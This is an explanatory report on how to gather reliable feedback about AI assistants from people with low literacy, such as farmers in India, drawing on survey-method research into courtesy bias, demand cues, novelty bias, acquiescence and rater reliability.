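# Eliciting reliable feedback on AI assistants from users with low literacy

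## What does reliable feedback mean when the user reads little or not at all?

AI assistants are programs that answer people's questions in conversation, by voice or text. They use a language model, a system that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Governments and charities now offer these assistants to farmers, patients and welfare claimants, many of whom read little or nothing. The people who build them need to know whether users understood the advice, whether it helped and whether it did harm. They can ask users, but someone who cannot read the question, has never rated anything and does not want to offend the interviewer may still give an answer, which will look the same in the data as any other.

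People in three older fields have struggled with this problem for about fifty years. Participatory appraisal began around 1980, when Robert Chambers of the Institute of Development Studies in Britain and others grew dissatisfied with long formal surveys and experts' brief field visits. Its practitioners ask villagers to do the analysis themselves by mapping, sorting and scoring on the ground, mostly without writing. Agricultural extension brings advice to farmers and carries farmers' experience back to researchers. Kisan Sarathi, an Indian extension platform, does this partly by phone. According to the government's Press Information Bureau, farmers' calls, texts and images reach experts who can see each farmer's earlier exchanges. Development evaluation tries to find out, mainly through household surveys, whether aid projects and public programmes had any effect. Some evaluators have also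 tested their own questions. For example, *Cognitive interviewing to improve women's empowerment questions in surveys* checks whether women understand such questions the way the survey's designers do.

### Who the users are

People with low literacy cannot read and write well enough to use ordinary written forms. This includes non-literate people, who cannot read at all. International statistics use a narrower test. In Our World in Data's *Literacy rates among adults* (2026), a person aged 15 or over counts as literate if they can read and write a simple sentence about their daily life. Someone can pass this test and still be unable to understand a job application or a sheet of health instructions.

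*The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*, from the UN Statistics Division, cites UNESCO estimates that 88% of the world's adults were literate by this test in 2024, up from 86% in 2015. The figure for sub-Saharan Africa was 69%. There are 93 literate women for every 100 literate men worldwide, but only 84 in sub-Saharan Africa and in Central and Southern Asia. UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world* puts the number of adults and young people without basic literacy at 739 million, two-thirds of them women.

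The number of people with low literacy must be larger than that, because many who can manage a simple sentence cannot manage a form. Much of the count also relies on people's own word, or that of someone else in their household, and the unsigned *Global literacy landscapes in the digital era* (2025) calls the total an underestimate for that reason. The basic statistic about these users is therefore itself based largely on survey answers about a touchy subject. People with low literacy also live in rich countries. Das, Dhuldhoya and Sager (2026), in *Adult Literacy Is Mysteriously Declining Across Many High-Income Countries*, estimate that 57 million American adults struggle with routine written tasks such as forms and prescription directions. That is 28% of American adults, up from 18% just over a decade ago.

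Low literacy often goes with poverty, low social standing and little experience of technology, and researchers often measure one of these while writing about another. *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (Maurya, 2026) compared six ways of asking 315 "low-literacy women" in northern India the same ten questions. Participants had to be adult married women without an undergraduate degree; 38% had no formal schooling, 44% had primary education and 18% had gone to secondary school. The study is therefore of women with limited schooling, most of whom probably read poorly, though some probably read perfectly well.

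India also shows how such users reach an assistant. In Maharashtra, farmers can ask a chatbot called MahaVISTAAR questions by voice or text, in their own language. According to the World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026), the program translates the question if necessary, searches sources such as research institutes and the agriculture department, and returns a short answer for the farmer's district, with its sources so that farmers know they can trust it. A farmer who cannot read loses that reassurance if the source appears only as text. FarmerChat, an app that the organisation Digital Green designed for low-literacy users, also accepts photographs of crops, according to Devex's *AI for agriculture*. Farmers can call the national assistant, Bharat-VISTAAR, from a basic phone, according to Open Magazine's *Bharat-VISTAAR Explained*. ICAR (2026), the country's agricultural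 research council, presented the assistant's launch in February 2026 as a way to strengthen agricultural extension.

Other people borrow a relative's phone, or ask a health worker or extension agent, who passes the question on. It is hard to say how many do so, but registrations for Kisan Sarathi, where human experts answer the questions, give some idea of how much people may rely on a go-between. IANS's *Kisan Sarathi connects nearly 3 crore farmers with digital advisory services* (2026) counts 29.5 million registered farmers. About 28.9 million of them signed up in person at a farm science centre, and 21,517 signed up through the mobile app.

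### What developers collect

Developers learn about their users' opinions mainly in these ways:

- Thumbs up or down. The user taps an icon under an answer. This takes a second, provided that the user knows what the icon stands for and that tapping it sends a message to somebody. On a phone call the equivalent is pressing a key.
- Survey ratings. An interviewer or a recorded voice asks how satisfied the user was, usually on a scale.
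- Comparisons. The user gets two answers to one question and picks the better. With spoken answers this means holding the first in memory while listening to the second.
- Complaints. These can hold the most detail, but only from users who know where to complain and think it worth the trouble.
- Usage logs. The system records what people asked, whether they hung up halfway and whether they came back.

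Logs avoid the problem of misunderstood questions because they record what users do without asking them anything. But they don't record opinions, and it is easy to read one into them. The World Bank takes MahaVISTAAR's 3 million downloads as proof that farmers and frontline staff are eager for the app's advice. A download shows only that somebody installed the app, and that person may have found it useless.

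### From question to answer

In survey researchers' standard account, a person answers a question by understanding it, retrieving the relevant memories, making a judgment and giving a response. *That Would Give the Kids a Little Challenge to the Brain!*, a study of questions about hunger for schoolchildren, credits this account to Tourangeau in 1984. For feedback on an assistant, it helps to divide the steps a little differently. Remembering the advice and judging it can be combined as forming an opinion, while giving a response is better split into fitting that opinion to the options on offer and deciding whether to voice it. *How do older adults receiving aged care services understand and respond*, a study of a health questionnaire in residential care, likewise calls the last stage "response mapping" and checks it for problems with the answer categories.

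Researchers use cognitive interviews to find problems with survey questions. The interviewer asks a draft question and then asks about the answer. *The devil is in the detail* dates the method to the 1980s. In *Using cognitive interviewing to bridge the intent‐interpretation gap*, a study of nutrition surveys in India, interviewers asked 25 questions and followed each with four or five probes, such as "What have I just asked you, in your own words?", "How did you remember that?" and "Was it easy or difficult to answer?"

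Suppose a farmer phones an assistant about yellowing leaves on her cotton and hears a minute of spoken advice. Two days later, a caller asks her to rate the relevance of the response from 1 to 5.

The user has to understand the question first, and low literacy can make that harder even though the caller reads it aloud. *Please speak in Hindi* draws on interviews about digital access in which villagers in Uttar Pradesh asked the interviewers to speak Hindi, although the questions were already in standard Hindi. The translators had chosen formal and technical words that nobody used in daily life. Explaining such words makes a question longer, and people then answer only part of it. People learn formal vocabulary largely through print and school, so those who read little seldom meet it. *What do you think it means?* describes the same problem among other respondents, in research on how health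 services adopt new methods, where a respondent may not know what counts as "evidence-based practice".

Next she has to form an opinion. She can't scroll back through a phone call as a reader could through a text answer, so she has to rely on memory. She also needs something to compare the answer with. If she has never used another assistant, she may not know that a better one would have asked about her soil, or that a fluent answer can be wrong. When the advice makes no sense, she may blame the phone connection or herself. The opinion she gives the caller may be one she formed on the spot because she was asked.

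To use a rating scale, the user must turn her opinion into a number. *Yes, no, maybe so*, which tested questions about maternity care in northern India, found that the women generally didn't understand Likert scales (graded answers, typically running from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree"). *Development of a tool to measure person-centered maternity care in developing settings* reports something similar from six interviews in Uttar Pradesh in 2016, where some women answered "sometimes" to statement after statement. That is a sensible answer to a question about how often something happens. Six interviews are very few, but the two studies had similar findings, and people plausibly learn to grade their agreement through schoolwork and forms.

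Finally, she decides what to say, and her low status matters most at this step. The caller might have some influence over her subsidy. She may think 2 but say 4 out of courtesy bias, the habit of giving a kinder answer than one believes, or she may say nothing. Maurya's experiment gives a hint of how much this step can matter when the subject is sensitive. Its questions covered periods, contraception and whether the woman could leave the house alone. When a local volunteer read the questions aloud and wrote down the replies, women answered 46% of them on average, the lowest share of the six methods. When a plain automated voice asked the same questions by phone, women answered 74%. Neither method required the women to read, so reading cannot explain the gap, but embarrassment in front of the volunteer might. This is only a hint because Maurya did not assign the methods at random and just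 four volunteers ran each of these two, so one or two awkward volunteers could account for much of the gap.

Reading questions aloud, the usual remedy for low literacy, therefore solves only part of the problem. It doesn't help a farmer who has no standard to judge the assistant by, and it may mean that someone she doesn't want to disappoint hears her answers.

### Bias, noise and the limits of averaging

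In everyday speech, reliable feedback is feedback people can act on. In the technical sense, reliability is only how much repeated or independent judgments of the same thing agree. Validity is how well a judgment tracks what the person collecting it wants to measure. If twenty neighbours all tell a visitor that the advice was excellent, their feedback is perfectly reliable but may not be valid at all.

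A simple model keeps the two apart. Write the rating that user $j$ gives to answer $i$ as

$$x_{ij} = t_i + b + e_{ij}$$

Here $t_i$ is the true opinion, what users on average honestly think of the answer. The bias $b$ is a push that all of them share, such as politeness. The noise $e_{ij}$ is everything peculiar to one user on one occasion: a bad line, a misheard word, a good mood. Averaged over $k$ users, the rating becomes

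$$\bar{x}_i = t_i + b + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_{ij}$$

If the noise is independent across users, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the last term has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$. It therefore shrinks towards zero as $k$ grows, while the bias $b$ stays the same.

How fast reliability grows with more raters follows from the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown each published in 1910. Let $R$ be the reliability of one rater, that is, the share of the variance in single ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. Averaging over $k$ raters divides the noise variance by $k$ and leaves the rest alone, which gives

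$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}$$

If users' true opinions of different answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of half a point, and the noise has a standard deviation of one point, the variances are 0.25 and 1, so $R = 0.25/1.25 = 0.2$. A single rating is close to worthless. With 20 raters, $R_k = 4/4.8$, or about 0.83, which is respectable. When users' individual ratings are erratic, the problem is therefore easy to fix by adding raters.

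If every user adds one point out of politeness, an answer they think deserves a 3 gets a rating near 4. With 20 raters, the average nearly always falls within about half a point of 4, and with 20,000 it barely varies from 4. Interviewing more people makes the average more precise, but it stays about one point too high.

The formula also assumes that raters err independently, which is often untrue in fieldwork. Each volunteer in Maurya's study handled 15 women. A volunteer who frowns at certain replies can bias all 15 women's answers in the same direction, so those answers carry less information than 15 independent ones would. A health worker who passes on the views of a whole village creates the same problem. The model also treats some real disagreement as noise. Advice to irrigate may be excellent for a farmer with a well and useless to a neighbour without one, so the average of their ratings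 describes neither farmer's experience.

A bias that raises every rating by the same amount leaves the order of the answers intact, so a developer could still tell which is best. Politeness does more harm when it raises the ratings of only some answers, such as those that users take to be the visitor's own. Raters who share such a bias agree with one another, and the calculation counts their agreement as reliability. If half of the variance behind that 0.2 is politeness of this kind, unrelated to merit, twenty raters still produce a reliability of 0.83. But the correlation between their average and users' true opinion is only about 0.65, and adding raters cannot raise it above 0.71. The ratings alone would not reveal this bias, so to detect it someone has to change how the question is put to users, for example by sending a different person to ask or by hiding whose answer is whose.

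## Why do people praise a product to the person who asks about it?

A farmer who thinks an assistant's advice deserves a 2 may rate it a 4 to spare the caller's feelings. She may instead have sensed what the caller hopes to hear and come to believe it, or she may worry that she will lose the service if she gives a low rating. These reasons need different remedies, but the rating alone doesn't show which one applies.

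### Politeness, cues and fear

Courtesy bias can occur only when someone gives an opinion to a listener. A farmer who is asked about an assistant has less reason to soften her answer if nobody hears it, or if the listener clearly doesn't mind whether she likes the assistant.

Demand characteristics, which the psychologist Martin Orne defined in 1959, are cues in a study that show participants which answer the investigator hopes for. *Yours is Better!* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) describes experiments in which undergraduates willingly did almost any task, however dull or uncomfortable, because they had agreed to put themselves under the experimenter's control. Participants often want the study to succeed, though some resent the experimenter and try to wreck it.

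Such cues can change what people believe, not only what they are willing to say. *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article* likens researchers who ignore this to biologists drawing conclusions from contaminated Petri dishes. The cues can also work without an interviewer. In *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments*, Iarygina, Hornbæk and Mottelson (2025) led people to believe that a keyboard they were testing was based on research. The belief improved their typing and their opinion of the keyboard. In a second study, a thought experiment about feeling that a virtual body is one's own, participants gave the answers that the hypothesis predicted even when they had not experienced the illusion.

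Some people praise a service out of self-interest, because they fear losing it. Jiwani, Mutua and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing courtesy reporting bias in facility-based surveys on person-centred maternity care*, suggest that a poor woman who depends on free maternity care might worry about offending the staff, losing access or suffering some reprisal. She may also mistake the researchers for staff. A friendly interviewer does little to reassure her, because she needs to believe that her answer can't be traced to her or won't reach anyone with power over her care. Self-interest can also lead people to complain, since a farmer who expects complaints to bring more help has a reason to complain about an assistant she likes.

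Jiwani and colleagues use "courtesy reporting bias" for all of these reasons, including fear, so when a clinic survey reports "courtesy bias," the respondents may have given praise because they were afraid. A habit of agreeing with any statement can also inflate praise, but that problem comes from agree-disagree wording.

### The Bangalore experiments

Dell and colleagues measured how much a cue of a few words can change people's answers. In July and August 2011 they interviewed 450 men in Bangalore, India. Of these, 250 drove auto rickshaws, which are three-wheeled taxis, and typically earned $5 to $10 a day. The other 200 were students at the Indian Institute of Science, an elite graduate school. Each man watched the same 21-second music clip on two identical smartphones and said which looked better, or whether they looked the same.

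Two graduate students did the interviews. One was a white foreigner who had been in Bangalore for about a month. The other was an Indian woman who had grown up in the neighbourhood and spoke Kannada, the local language. She also translated when the foreigner interviewed the drivers.

Following a script, the interviewer cued the men by pointing to one of the phones and saying that it "uses my new player". The two clips in the first experiment were identical, but across all groups 103 men preferred the one on that phone, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference.

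In the second experiment, the interviewer claimed the plainly worse clip, which had about one twenty-eighth as many pixels as the other and half the frame rate. For comparison, other men saw the same unequal pair without the interviewer claiming either clip. Every condition had 50 men. In the table, clip A is the one the interviewer claimed, and in the unequal pairs it is always the worse one.

| Clips | Participants | Who asked | Chose A | Chose B | Same |
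|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Drivers | Foreigner with translator | 35 | 7 | 8 |
| Identical | Drivers | Local interviewer | 19 | 9 | 22 |
| Identical | Students | Foreigner | 25 | 11 | 14 |
| Identical | Students | Local interviewer | 24 | 14 | 12 |
| A worse | Drivers | Foreigner with translator | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| A worse | Drivers | Local interviewer | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| A worse | Drivers | No claim to either clip | 4 | 38 | 8 |
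| A worse | Students | Foreigner | 10 | 38 | 2 |
| A worse | Students | No claim to either clip | 1 | 47 | 2 |

The drivers could see the difference between the clips, since only 4 in 50 chose the worse one without the cue. When the worse clip belonged to the foreigner, 27 did. A team that sent the foreigner would have concluded that the worse clip was, if anything, the better one, while a team that sent the local interviewer would have leaned towards the other clip. More interviews by the foreigner would not have corrected the result, because the cue pushes answers towards the same clip every time.

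Dell and colleagues lean towards thinking that the men believed their praise and weren't just being polite, because they gave such good reasons. One student praised the better frame rate of a clip that was identical to the other. A driver found the colours on the other phone too light. But a man who had only been polite would also have to come up with a reason when asked "Why?", so such detail may not be a sign of sincerity. One participant, having given an honest opinion, added "so please don't be cross with me if it wasn't the right one", which sounds like worry about the listener. The experiment can't settle whether the men were sincere, but it does show that a detailed and confident explanation doesn't prove the product is better.

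The study is only partly evidence about poor or uneducated users, though people often cite it that way. Most of the drivers had some high-school education, and nobody had to read anything. The drivers differed from the students in status, income and experience with sophisticated technology all at once. All the participants were men and both interviewers were women. The foreign interviewer always met the drivers with the translator, so the extra person may have mattered as much as the foreigner's status. There was only one interviewer of each kind, so some of the gap between their results could be due to personal manner.

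The statistical evidence for that gap is also mixed. Among drivers who preferred one clip, the difference between interviewers was not significant with identical clips (p = 0.13) and only just significant with unequal ones (p = 0.049). These tests leave out the drivers who said "same". With identical clips that was the correct answer, and 22 drivers gave it to the local interviewer but only eight to the foreigner. If those drivers are included, 35 of 50 chose the foreigner's clip and 19 of 50 chose the local interviewer's, a difference that chance would produce less than once in a hundred times. Choosing a test after seeing the data is bad practice, so this result is more a reason to repeat the experiment with several interviewers than a firm finding.

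### The pull of a new version

The words "my new player" give two cues, that the player is the interviewer's and that it is new. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, tested the effect of newness separately at the University of Washington. They gave 48 people four pairs of products: mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The two products in a pair worked identically and differed only in superficial features, such as colour and font, and in whether they were labelled "old" or "new". The researchers rotated the labels, so a preference for one colour could not explain the results.

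Up to 77% of participants preferred the version labelled "new", compared with the roughly half expected if the label had no effect. The label raised ratings of the search engine by up to 7.1%. Ratings of the chatbots instead followed preference, with participants rating the one they preferred up to 11.6% higher than the identical one. Participants even missed the target 9.7% less often with the "new" mouse. Ma and colleagues also measured technology readiness, people's general inclination to take up and trust new technology, and found that it did not reduce the label's effect.

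Some of the effect in Bangalore may therefore have been enthusiasm for anything new. That can't explain why the effect was larger for the foreign interviewer than for the local one, since both used the same script. A developer who tells farmers that an assistant has improved, and then asks whether they like it, will get some praise prompted by the announcement. Early enthusiasm for a technology also tends to fade, so a rating from the first week may be higher than one from the third month for reasons unrelated to the assistant's advice.

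### Studies that found little or no bias

Other researchers have looked for such effects and failed to find them. A World Bank blog post on survey methods describes five online experiments by Mummolo and Peterson (2018), which repeated published political science studies. Participants who learned the researchers' hypothesis beforehand gave the same answers as everyone else. Even a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis had an effect in only a couple of samples, and that effect was not robust.

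Those online participants answered questions about topics such as a white supremacist rally or the use of military force, on which many people already have views, and no researcher was watching them. The rickshaw drivers had a few seconds to form an opinion about two video players while the supposed developer stood beside them. Cues plausibly influence people most when their opinions are weakest. If so, a first-time user of an assistant is more like the drivers than the online participants.

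The same post describes a study by Dhar, Jain and Jayachandran of a programme on gender attitudes in Indian schools. They first measured how prone each pupil was to give answers that made them look good, by asking about implausible virtues such as never feeling jealous. The programme's measured effect was no larger among pupils who claimed many of these virtues. As the post points out, this doesn't rule out bias, because the programme's real effect on those pupils may have been different, which could hide the bias.

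Jiwani and colleagues report the most relevant null result. They asked women from poor informal settlements in Nairobi, Kenya, and Lusaka, Zambia, how staff had treated them during childbirth. Some answered in person at a health facility and others by phone one to two weeks after leaving. If women hold back criticism while staff are nearby, the scores from the facilities should be higher.

In Nairobi the average score was 70.2% in the facility and 69.3% by phone. In Lusaka it was 56.8% in the facility and 57.5% by phone, the opposite of the expected difference. Neither city's difference was significant. After adjusting for differences between the groups of women, the confidence intervals for both cities are consistent with a bias of at most about three points out of 100.

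This ceiling holds only if the women on the phone were candid. The researchers recruited everyone in the facility, including those they phoned later, so a woman who mistook them for staff there may still have thought they were staff when they called. If both groups held back equally, the comparison would not reveal it. The phone surveys also reached fewer women, 81% against 96% in Lusaka and 91% against 100% in Nairobi, and those not reached may have had different experiences.

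Earlier studies did find that answers differed by interview setting. Jiwani and colleagues report that women interviewed at home in rural Kenya gave lower scores than those interviewed in a facility, as did women interviewed by phone on the outskirts of Nairobi. Patients in Pakistan and Madagascar also answered more favourably in facilities than in household surveys, although visitors to outreach camps in Pakistan were more critical when interviewed at the camp.

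One possible reason for the difference is the kind of question. On the maternity survey's 30 items, women report how often something happened: never, a few times, most of the time or all the time. Such answers leave less room for politeness than a verdict on whose video player is better, which may help explain why the results from Nairobi and Lusaka look so unlike those from Bangalore. The kind of question can't explain the disagreement with the earlier Kenyan studies, because those used the same scale.

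Schooling is another possible explanation, since at least two-thirds of the women in Nairobi and Lusaka had secondary education, and people with more schooling may find it easier to criticise a nurse. The evidence for this is thin. Jiwani and colleagues also found no gap within subgroups of women, though the subgroups were small, and they describe the earlier Nairobi study's setting as similar to their own. Their results still provide little evidence about women who can't read.

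Timing seems a better explanation to me of some of the earlier gaps than place does.

 

One of those studies found lower scores among women interviewed more than a week after they went home. Joy over a new baby may make bad memories less noticeable at first, and interviews at home or by phone usually take place later than interviews on the ward. In Lusaka, both surveys took place one to two weeks after the women went home, so timing could not produce a gap between their results, and the surveys found no gap.

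An average over 30 items can also hide a change in the answers that matter most. In Nairobi, 2.7% of the women interviewed by phone (about eight of 300) reported physical abuse, compared with none of the 112 interviewed in the facility. The difference was not significant, and in Lusaka slightly more women reported abuse in person than by phone, so these results don't prove that women kept quiet about abuse when interviewed in person. Still, anyone who wants to know whether an assistant does harm should look at reports of harm separately, because a few missing reports would barely change the average score.

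### Which remedies work

Hiding ownership has the strongest evidence. In Bangalore, replacing the foreigner and translator with the local interviewer cut the share of drivers who chose the worse clip from 54% to 36%. Removing the ownership claim cut it to 8%. Someone comparing two versions of an assistant can hide ownership by calling neither one "ours" or "new" and by not telling the interviewer which is which, as some crop trials do with seed varieties.

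Hiding who is behind a product is much harder when the study covers a single assistant that farmers already use. The farmers know it belongs to the agriculture ministry because the ministry told them to call it. Dell and colleagues concede that evaluators can rarely remove every association between themselves and a product, and Orne warned that participants who get no obvious cue about a study's purpose will guess at it anyway.

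Evaluators can at least be separate from the provider. The World Bank post lists this as a usual precaution, with different staff asking the questions some time after the programme. Dell and colleagues cite an Indonesian study in which government workers collected satisfaction data in health centres, and patients' reluctance to criticise was a problem. Fear or courtesy could explain this reluctance, but the result doesn't show how much more an outsider would have learned. Users also have to be able to see the separation, because an independent evaluator who arrives in the ministry's car with the local extension agent will seem to work for the ministry.

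Matching interviewers to users helps in some places and can backfire in others. Besides the Bangalore result, Dell and colleagues describe an American study in which 16 Indian graduate students evaluated a website. Those who spoke to an Indian interviewer gave more feedback than those who spoke to an American one.

Users may speak more freely to a stranger they will never meet again, but only if they trust the stranger. According to Dell and colleagues' summary, Weinreb's 2006 study in rural Kenya found that respondents admitted lying to interviewers from outside, whose motives they suspected because nobody in the community knew them. People can also withhold answers from interviewers they know. In Maurya's experiment in northern India, women answered fewer than half of some intimate questions when a local volunteer asked them.

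These findings are compatible if people consider how an answer might harm them, since a stranger might pass it to the authorities or a neighbour might repeat it to other neighbours. Feedback on farming advice is seldom intimate, so a local interviewer is probably the better choice for it, provided they do not also promote the assistant. For advice on contraception or debt, a local interviewer may be the worst choice. An interviewer whom the community knows but who has no connection with the service looks the most promising, but no study here tested one.

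Asking later and elsewhere is easy to arrange, but the maternity studies give mixed evidence for it, and people forget details over time. In northern Nigeria, researchers phoned women 14 months after an interview in the facility, and more of them reported problems, such as staff refusing them a companion during birth, than had in the interview. They may have felt freer to speak, or they may have remembered the birth differently. For an assistant, a call after a few days seems a reasonable compromise, since the farmer has had time to try the advice and can still recall it. An automated call also removes the human listener, but it has its own drawbacks.

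Several of these researchers also recommend asking people what happened instead of what they thought of the product. "What did it tell you to do, and did you do it?" is harder to answer with a compliment than "Was it helpful?" A label can also change what happens, as it did when it reduced people's errors with a mouse, but in that experiment it affected performance less than preference.

### Does hearing criticism free people to criticise?

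Social proof is the influence of what other people say or do on someone who is unsure how to act. Vashistha, Okeke and colleagues (2018) studied its effect on response bias in *You Can Always Do Better!* An evaluator could use it by playing users a few critical comments from people like themselves before asking for their own view. This would cost almost nothing, and a user who has heard a neighbour complain may feel that complaining is allowed.

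But she may also just repeat what the neighbour said, in which case her rating falls without becoming more honest. An evaluator could check for this by playing favourable comments to a second group of users. If those comments raise ratings about as much as the critical ones lower them, users are probably following their peers, and neither set of ratings can measure what they think.

The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias* summarises an online experiment in which researchers manipulated the ratings that users of a website saw. False praise attracted more praise and raised final ratings by 25% on average, whereas users corrected false criticism. People may therefore echo praise more readily than criticism, in which case a user who joins in a neighbour's complaint may well mean it. The comparison is loose, because these users were voting on a website and had no researcher to please, unlike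 people interviewed in a village.

Given that doubt, peer comments are better for finding faults than for producing scores. A developer can check whether a reported fault exists, regardless of who prompted the report. To see how much participants merely repeat peer comments, an evaluator could include a comment about a fault the product doesn't have and count how many people mention it.

A similar method can measure how much users favour a product because its makers are asking, when the makers can't hide who they are. The World Bank post suggests telling some participants, chosen at random, that the researchers expect one result and telling others that they expect the opposite. Suppose two teams have each built a version of an assistant, and each team asks half of the users which version they prefer, after telling them that it favours its own. If 70% prefer version A when team A asks and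 40% prefer it when team B asks, the true figure probably lies somewhere between, and the evaluation doesn't show which version is better. If the figures are 70% and 62%, most users prefer version A whichever team asks. This reasoning assumes that few users go against the team out of spite, and that users find it about equally hard to disappoint either team.

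## Which questions and answer scales work for people with little schooling?

A farmer who feels free to criticise an assistant can still give a useless answer if she misunderstands the question or the scale. Evaluators have not settled on a format that avoids this. *Measurement, determinants and outcomes of maternal care satisfaction in Nigeria* (Ope, Wasan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 studies. Some used scales of three to seven points, others offered "yes" and "no" or "good" and "poor", and the instruments differed too much for the reviewers to pool the results. Of the 31 studies that reported a satisfaction rate, 20 reported 80% or more. The care may have been good, but some question formats also make it easiest to answer with praise.

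Few of the researchers who have tested these formats checked whether people could read. Most recorded years of schooling or nothing at all.

### Agree-disagree statements

An agree-disagree item presents a statement, such as "The health facility is clean". The respondent has to understand it, compare it with her own view and report how well the two match. If she loses track, she can just say yes. Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. It differs from courtesy, which leads a patient to agree that the clinic is clean and deny that it is dirty. An acquiescent patient agrees with both statements.

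Satisfaction surveys usually contain only favourable statements, so patients who agree with any statement give the same answers as satisfied patients. The World Bank's *Pitfalls of Patient Satisfaction Surveys and How to Avoid Them* describes a Nigerian survey with 20 such statements. At least 90% of patients agreed with each one, and satisfaction stayed high even at clinics that lacked drugs, electricity or equipment.

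*Bias in patient satisfaction surveys* (Dunsch, Evans and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with more than 2,200 Nigerian patients. Each patient responded to either the usual positive statements or negative ones, assigned at random. Satisfaction was 95% with the positive wording and 87% with the negative. The gap reached 19 points on individual questions. According to a World Bank post by Evans, 88% of patients agreed that "The lab fees were reasonable today", but only 69% disagreed that "The lab fees were too expensive".

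A little algebra shows what these figures can tell a developer. Suppose that a share $q$ of patients agree with anything, and that a share $s$ of the others are satisfied. The two wordings then give

$$P_{+} = (1-q)s + q, \qquad P_{-} = (1-q)s$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves $q$, which is 8% on average and 19% for the lab fees. We don't know what those patients thought of their care, so the true figure could be anywhere from 87%, if none of them were satisfied, to 95%, if all of them were. Averaging the results from the two wordings gives 91%, which assumes that half of them were satisfied.

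The model is crude. Some patients may have had trouble with the negative statements, and a fee can seem a little unreasonable without being "too expensive". Patients' courtesy also raises reported satisfaction under both wordings, so the true figure could be below 87%.

### Why balanced wording can't repair one person's answer

Each patient in that experiment heard only one wording. Questionnaire designers more often give everyone a mixture of positive and negative statements.

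 *Two Forms of Social Inequality in Students' Socio-Emotional Skills* used a questionnaire that pairs a positive with a negative item for each personality trait, on the ground that this removes the bias. For a total score, it largely does. Let $t$ be the respondent's real opinion, $a$ her tendency to agree and $e$ noise. After reversing the scale of the negative item, her two answers are

$$x_{+} = t + a + e_1, \qquad x_{-} = t - a + e_2$$

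The average of the two is $t + (e_1+e_2)/2$, so $a$ drops out. Each answer taken alone is still wrong by $a$.

Suppose that a farmer gives 5 out of 5 for agreement with "The advice was easy to follow" and 4 for "The advice was confusing". Reversing the second answer turns the 4 into a 2. Laajaj, Macours and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges to capture the big five personality traits in non-WEIRD populations*, set out the standard correction, which takes half the difference between the two kinds of item, here 1.5, subtracts it from the positive item and adds it to the reversed one. Both answers become 3.5. (In practice, researchers average the correction over several such pairs.)

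But the farmer may have found the advice easy and misheard the second statement, in which case 5 was the right score. She may also have found the advice confusing and answered the first statement politely, in which case 2 was right. Such errors may roughly cancel out over several hundred farmers, but a developer who needs to know whether this farmer understood how much pesticide to mix will have to ask her again.

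### Personality questionnaires in poor rural areas

The most thorough tests of agree-disagree scales among people with little schooling concern personality rather than satisfaction. *Measuring Skills in Developing Countries* (Laajaj and Macours, 2021) studied farmers in western Kenya who averaged six years of schooling. Interviewers questioned 937 farmers, then asked 918 of them the same questions about three weeks later. The interview had three parts: tests of reading, arithmetic and reasoning; statements about personality and attitudes, mostly answered on a five-point agreement scale; and questions about farming.

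The table gives two measures of reliability. The test-retest correlation measures how closely the first set of scores matches the second. Cronbach's alpha measures how strongly answers to different questions correlate within one sitting. When all the questions are equally correlated, alpha is given by the Spearman-Brown formula, with questions in place of raters.

| Part of the interview | Test-retest correlation | Cronbach's alpha |
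|---|---|---|
| Reading, arithmetic and reasoning | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Personality and attitudes | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Farming knowledge | 0.31 | 0.45 |

All three rows come from the same farmers, so erratic answering by people with little schooling can't fully explain the low figures. In studies done mostly in rich countries, personality scales typically have test-retest correlations of 0.73 to 0.82.

The farming questions failed because nearly everyone knew the answers to those with one right answer, and the right answers to the others depended on the field. For example, the best number of seeds per hole varies with the seeds' quality and spacing. Quizzes that test users on an assistant's advice could have the same problems.

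Acquiescence explains part of the trouble with the personality statements. Farmers with no schooling had acquiescence scores twice as high as those with ten years of schooling, and in the pilot people said yes more readily when they had not fully understood. Farmers who agreed more also tended to harvest less maize (a correlation of −0.15). If users of an assistant behave the same way, an agree-disagree survey could show the highest satisfaction among the farmers the assistant serves worst.

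The habit of agreeing can also make a questionnaire look more reliable than it is. Laajaj and Macours repeated the work with 804 farmers in Colombia, where the personality score had a test-retest correlation of 0.70. The correlation fell to 0.64 after they corrected for this habit and regrouped the questions, which suggests that some of the stability came from people's answering habits.

Laajaj and colleagues then looked at 29 face-to-face surveys that asked 94,751 people in 23 low- and middle-income countries about the "Big Five" personality traits, such as conscientiousness and emotional stability. When these questions work, answers about the same trait cluster together. Correcting for acquiescence reduced from 17 to one the cases in which a question ran opposite to others about the same trait.

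The clusters were still poor. On an index of similarity to the American pattern, where 0.85 counts as fair, the surveys averaged about 0.73. Internet volunteers from 14 of the same countries averaged 0.90, so culture is unlikely to be the main cause. Lack of schooling doesn't fully explain the poor clusters either, because the index was no higher among survey respondents with some higher education. The volunteers had chosen to take a personality test and wanted the result, which may have made them more careful.

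Unusually, many of these surveys included a reading test, which the researchers used as a stand-in for cognitive ability. Within countries, people with lower scores were more likely to agree with contradictory statements. This result bears more directly on low literacy than any based on schooling, though the test can't separate reading from the other abilities that go with it. *Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)* found acquiescence in the general population of Germany, so the problem isn't limited to poor countries.

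### Five-point scales, faces and ladders

If a scale uses "good" or "satisfied" instead of "agree", respondents no longer have to judge a statement, but they still have to decide where "good" ends and "very good" begins, and they may draw that line in different places. In the Kenyan study, relatives and other villagers rated the farmers on 14 skills. For seven of these, two people's ratings of the same farmer agreed less than one person's ratings of two different farmers. The ratings depended about as much on how people used the scale as on which farmer they were rating. Two users who rate an AI assistant 4 and 3 may therefore have had the same experience.

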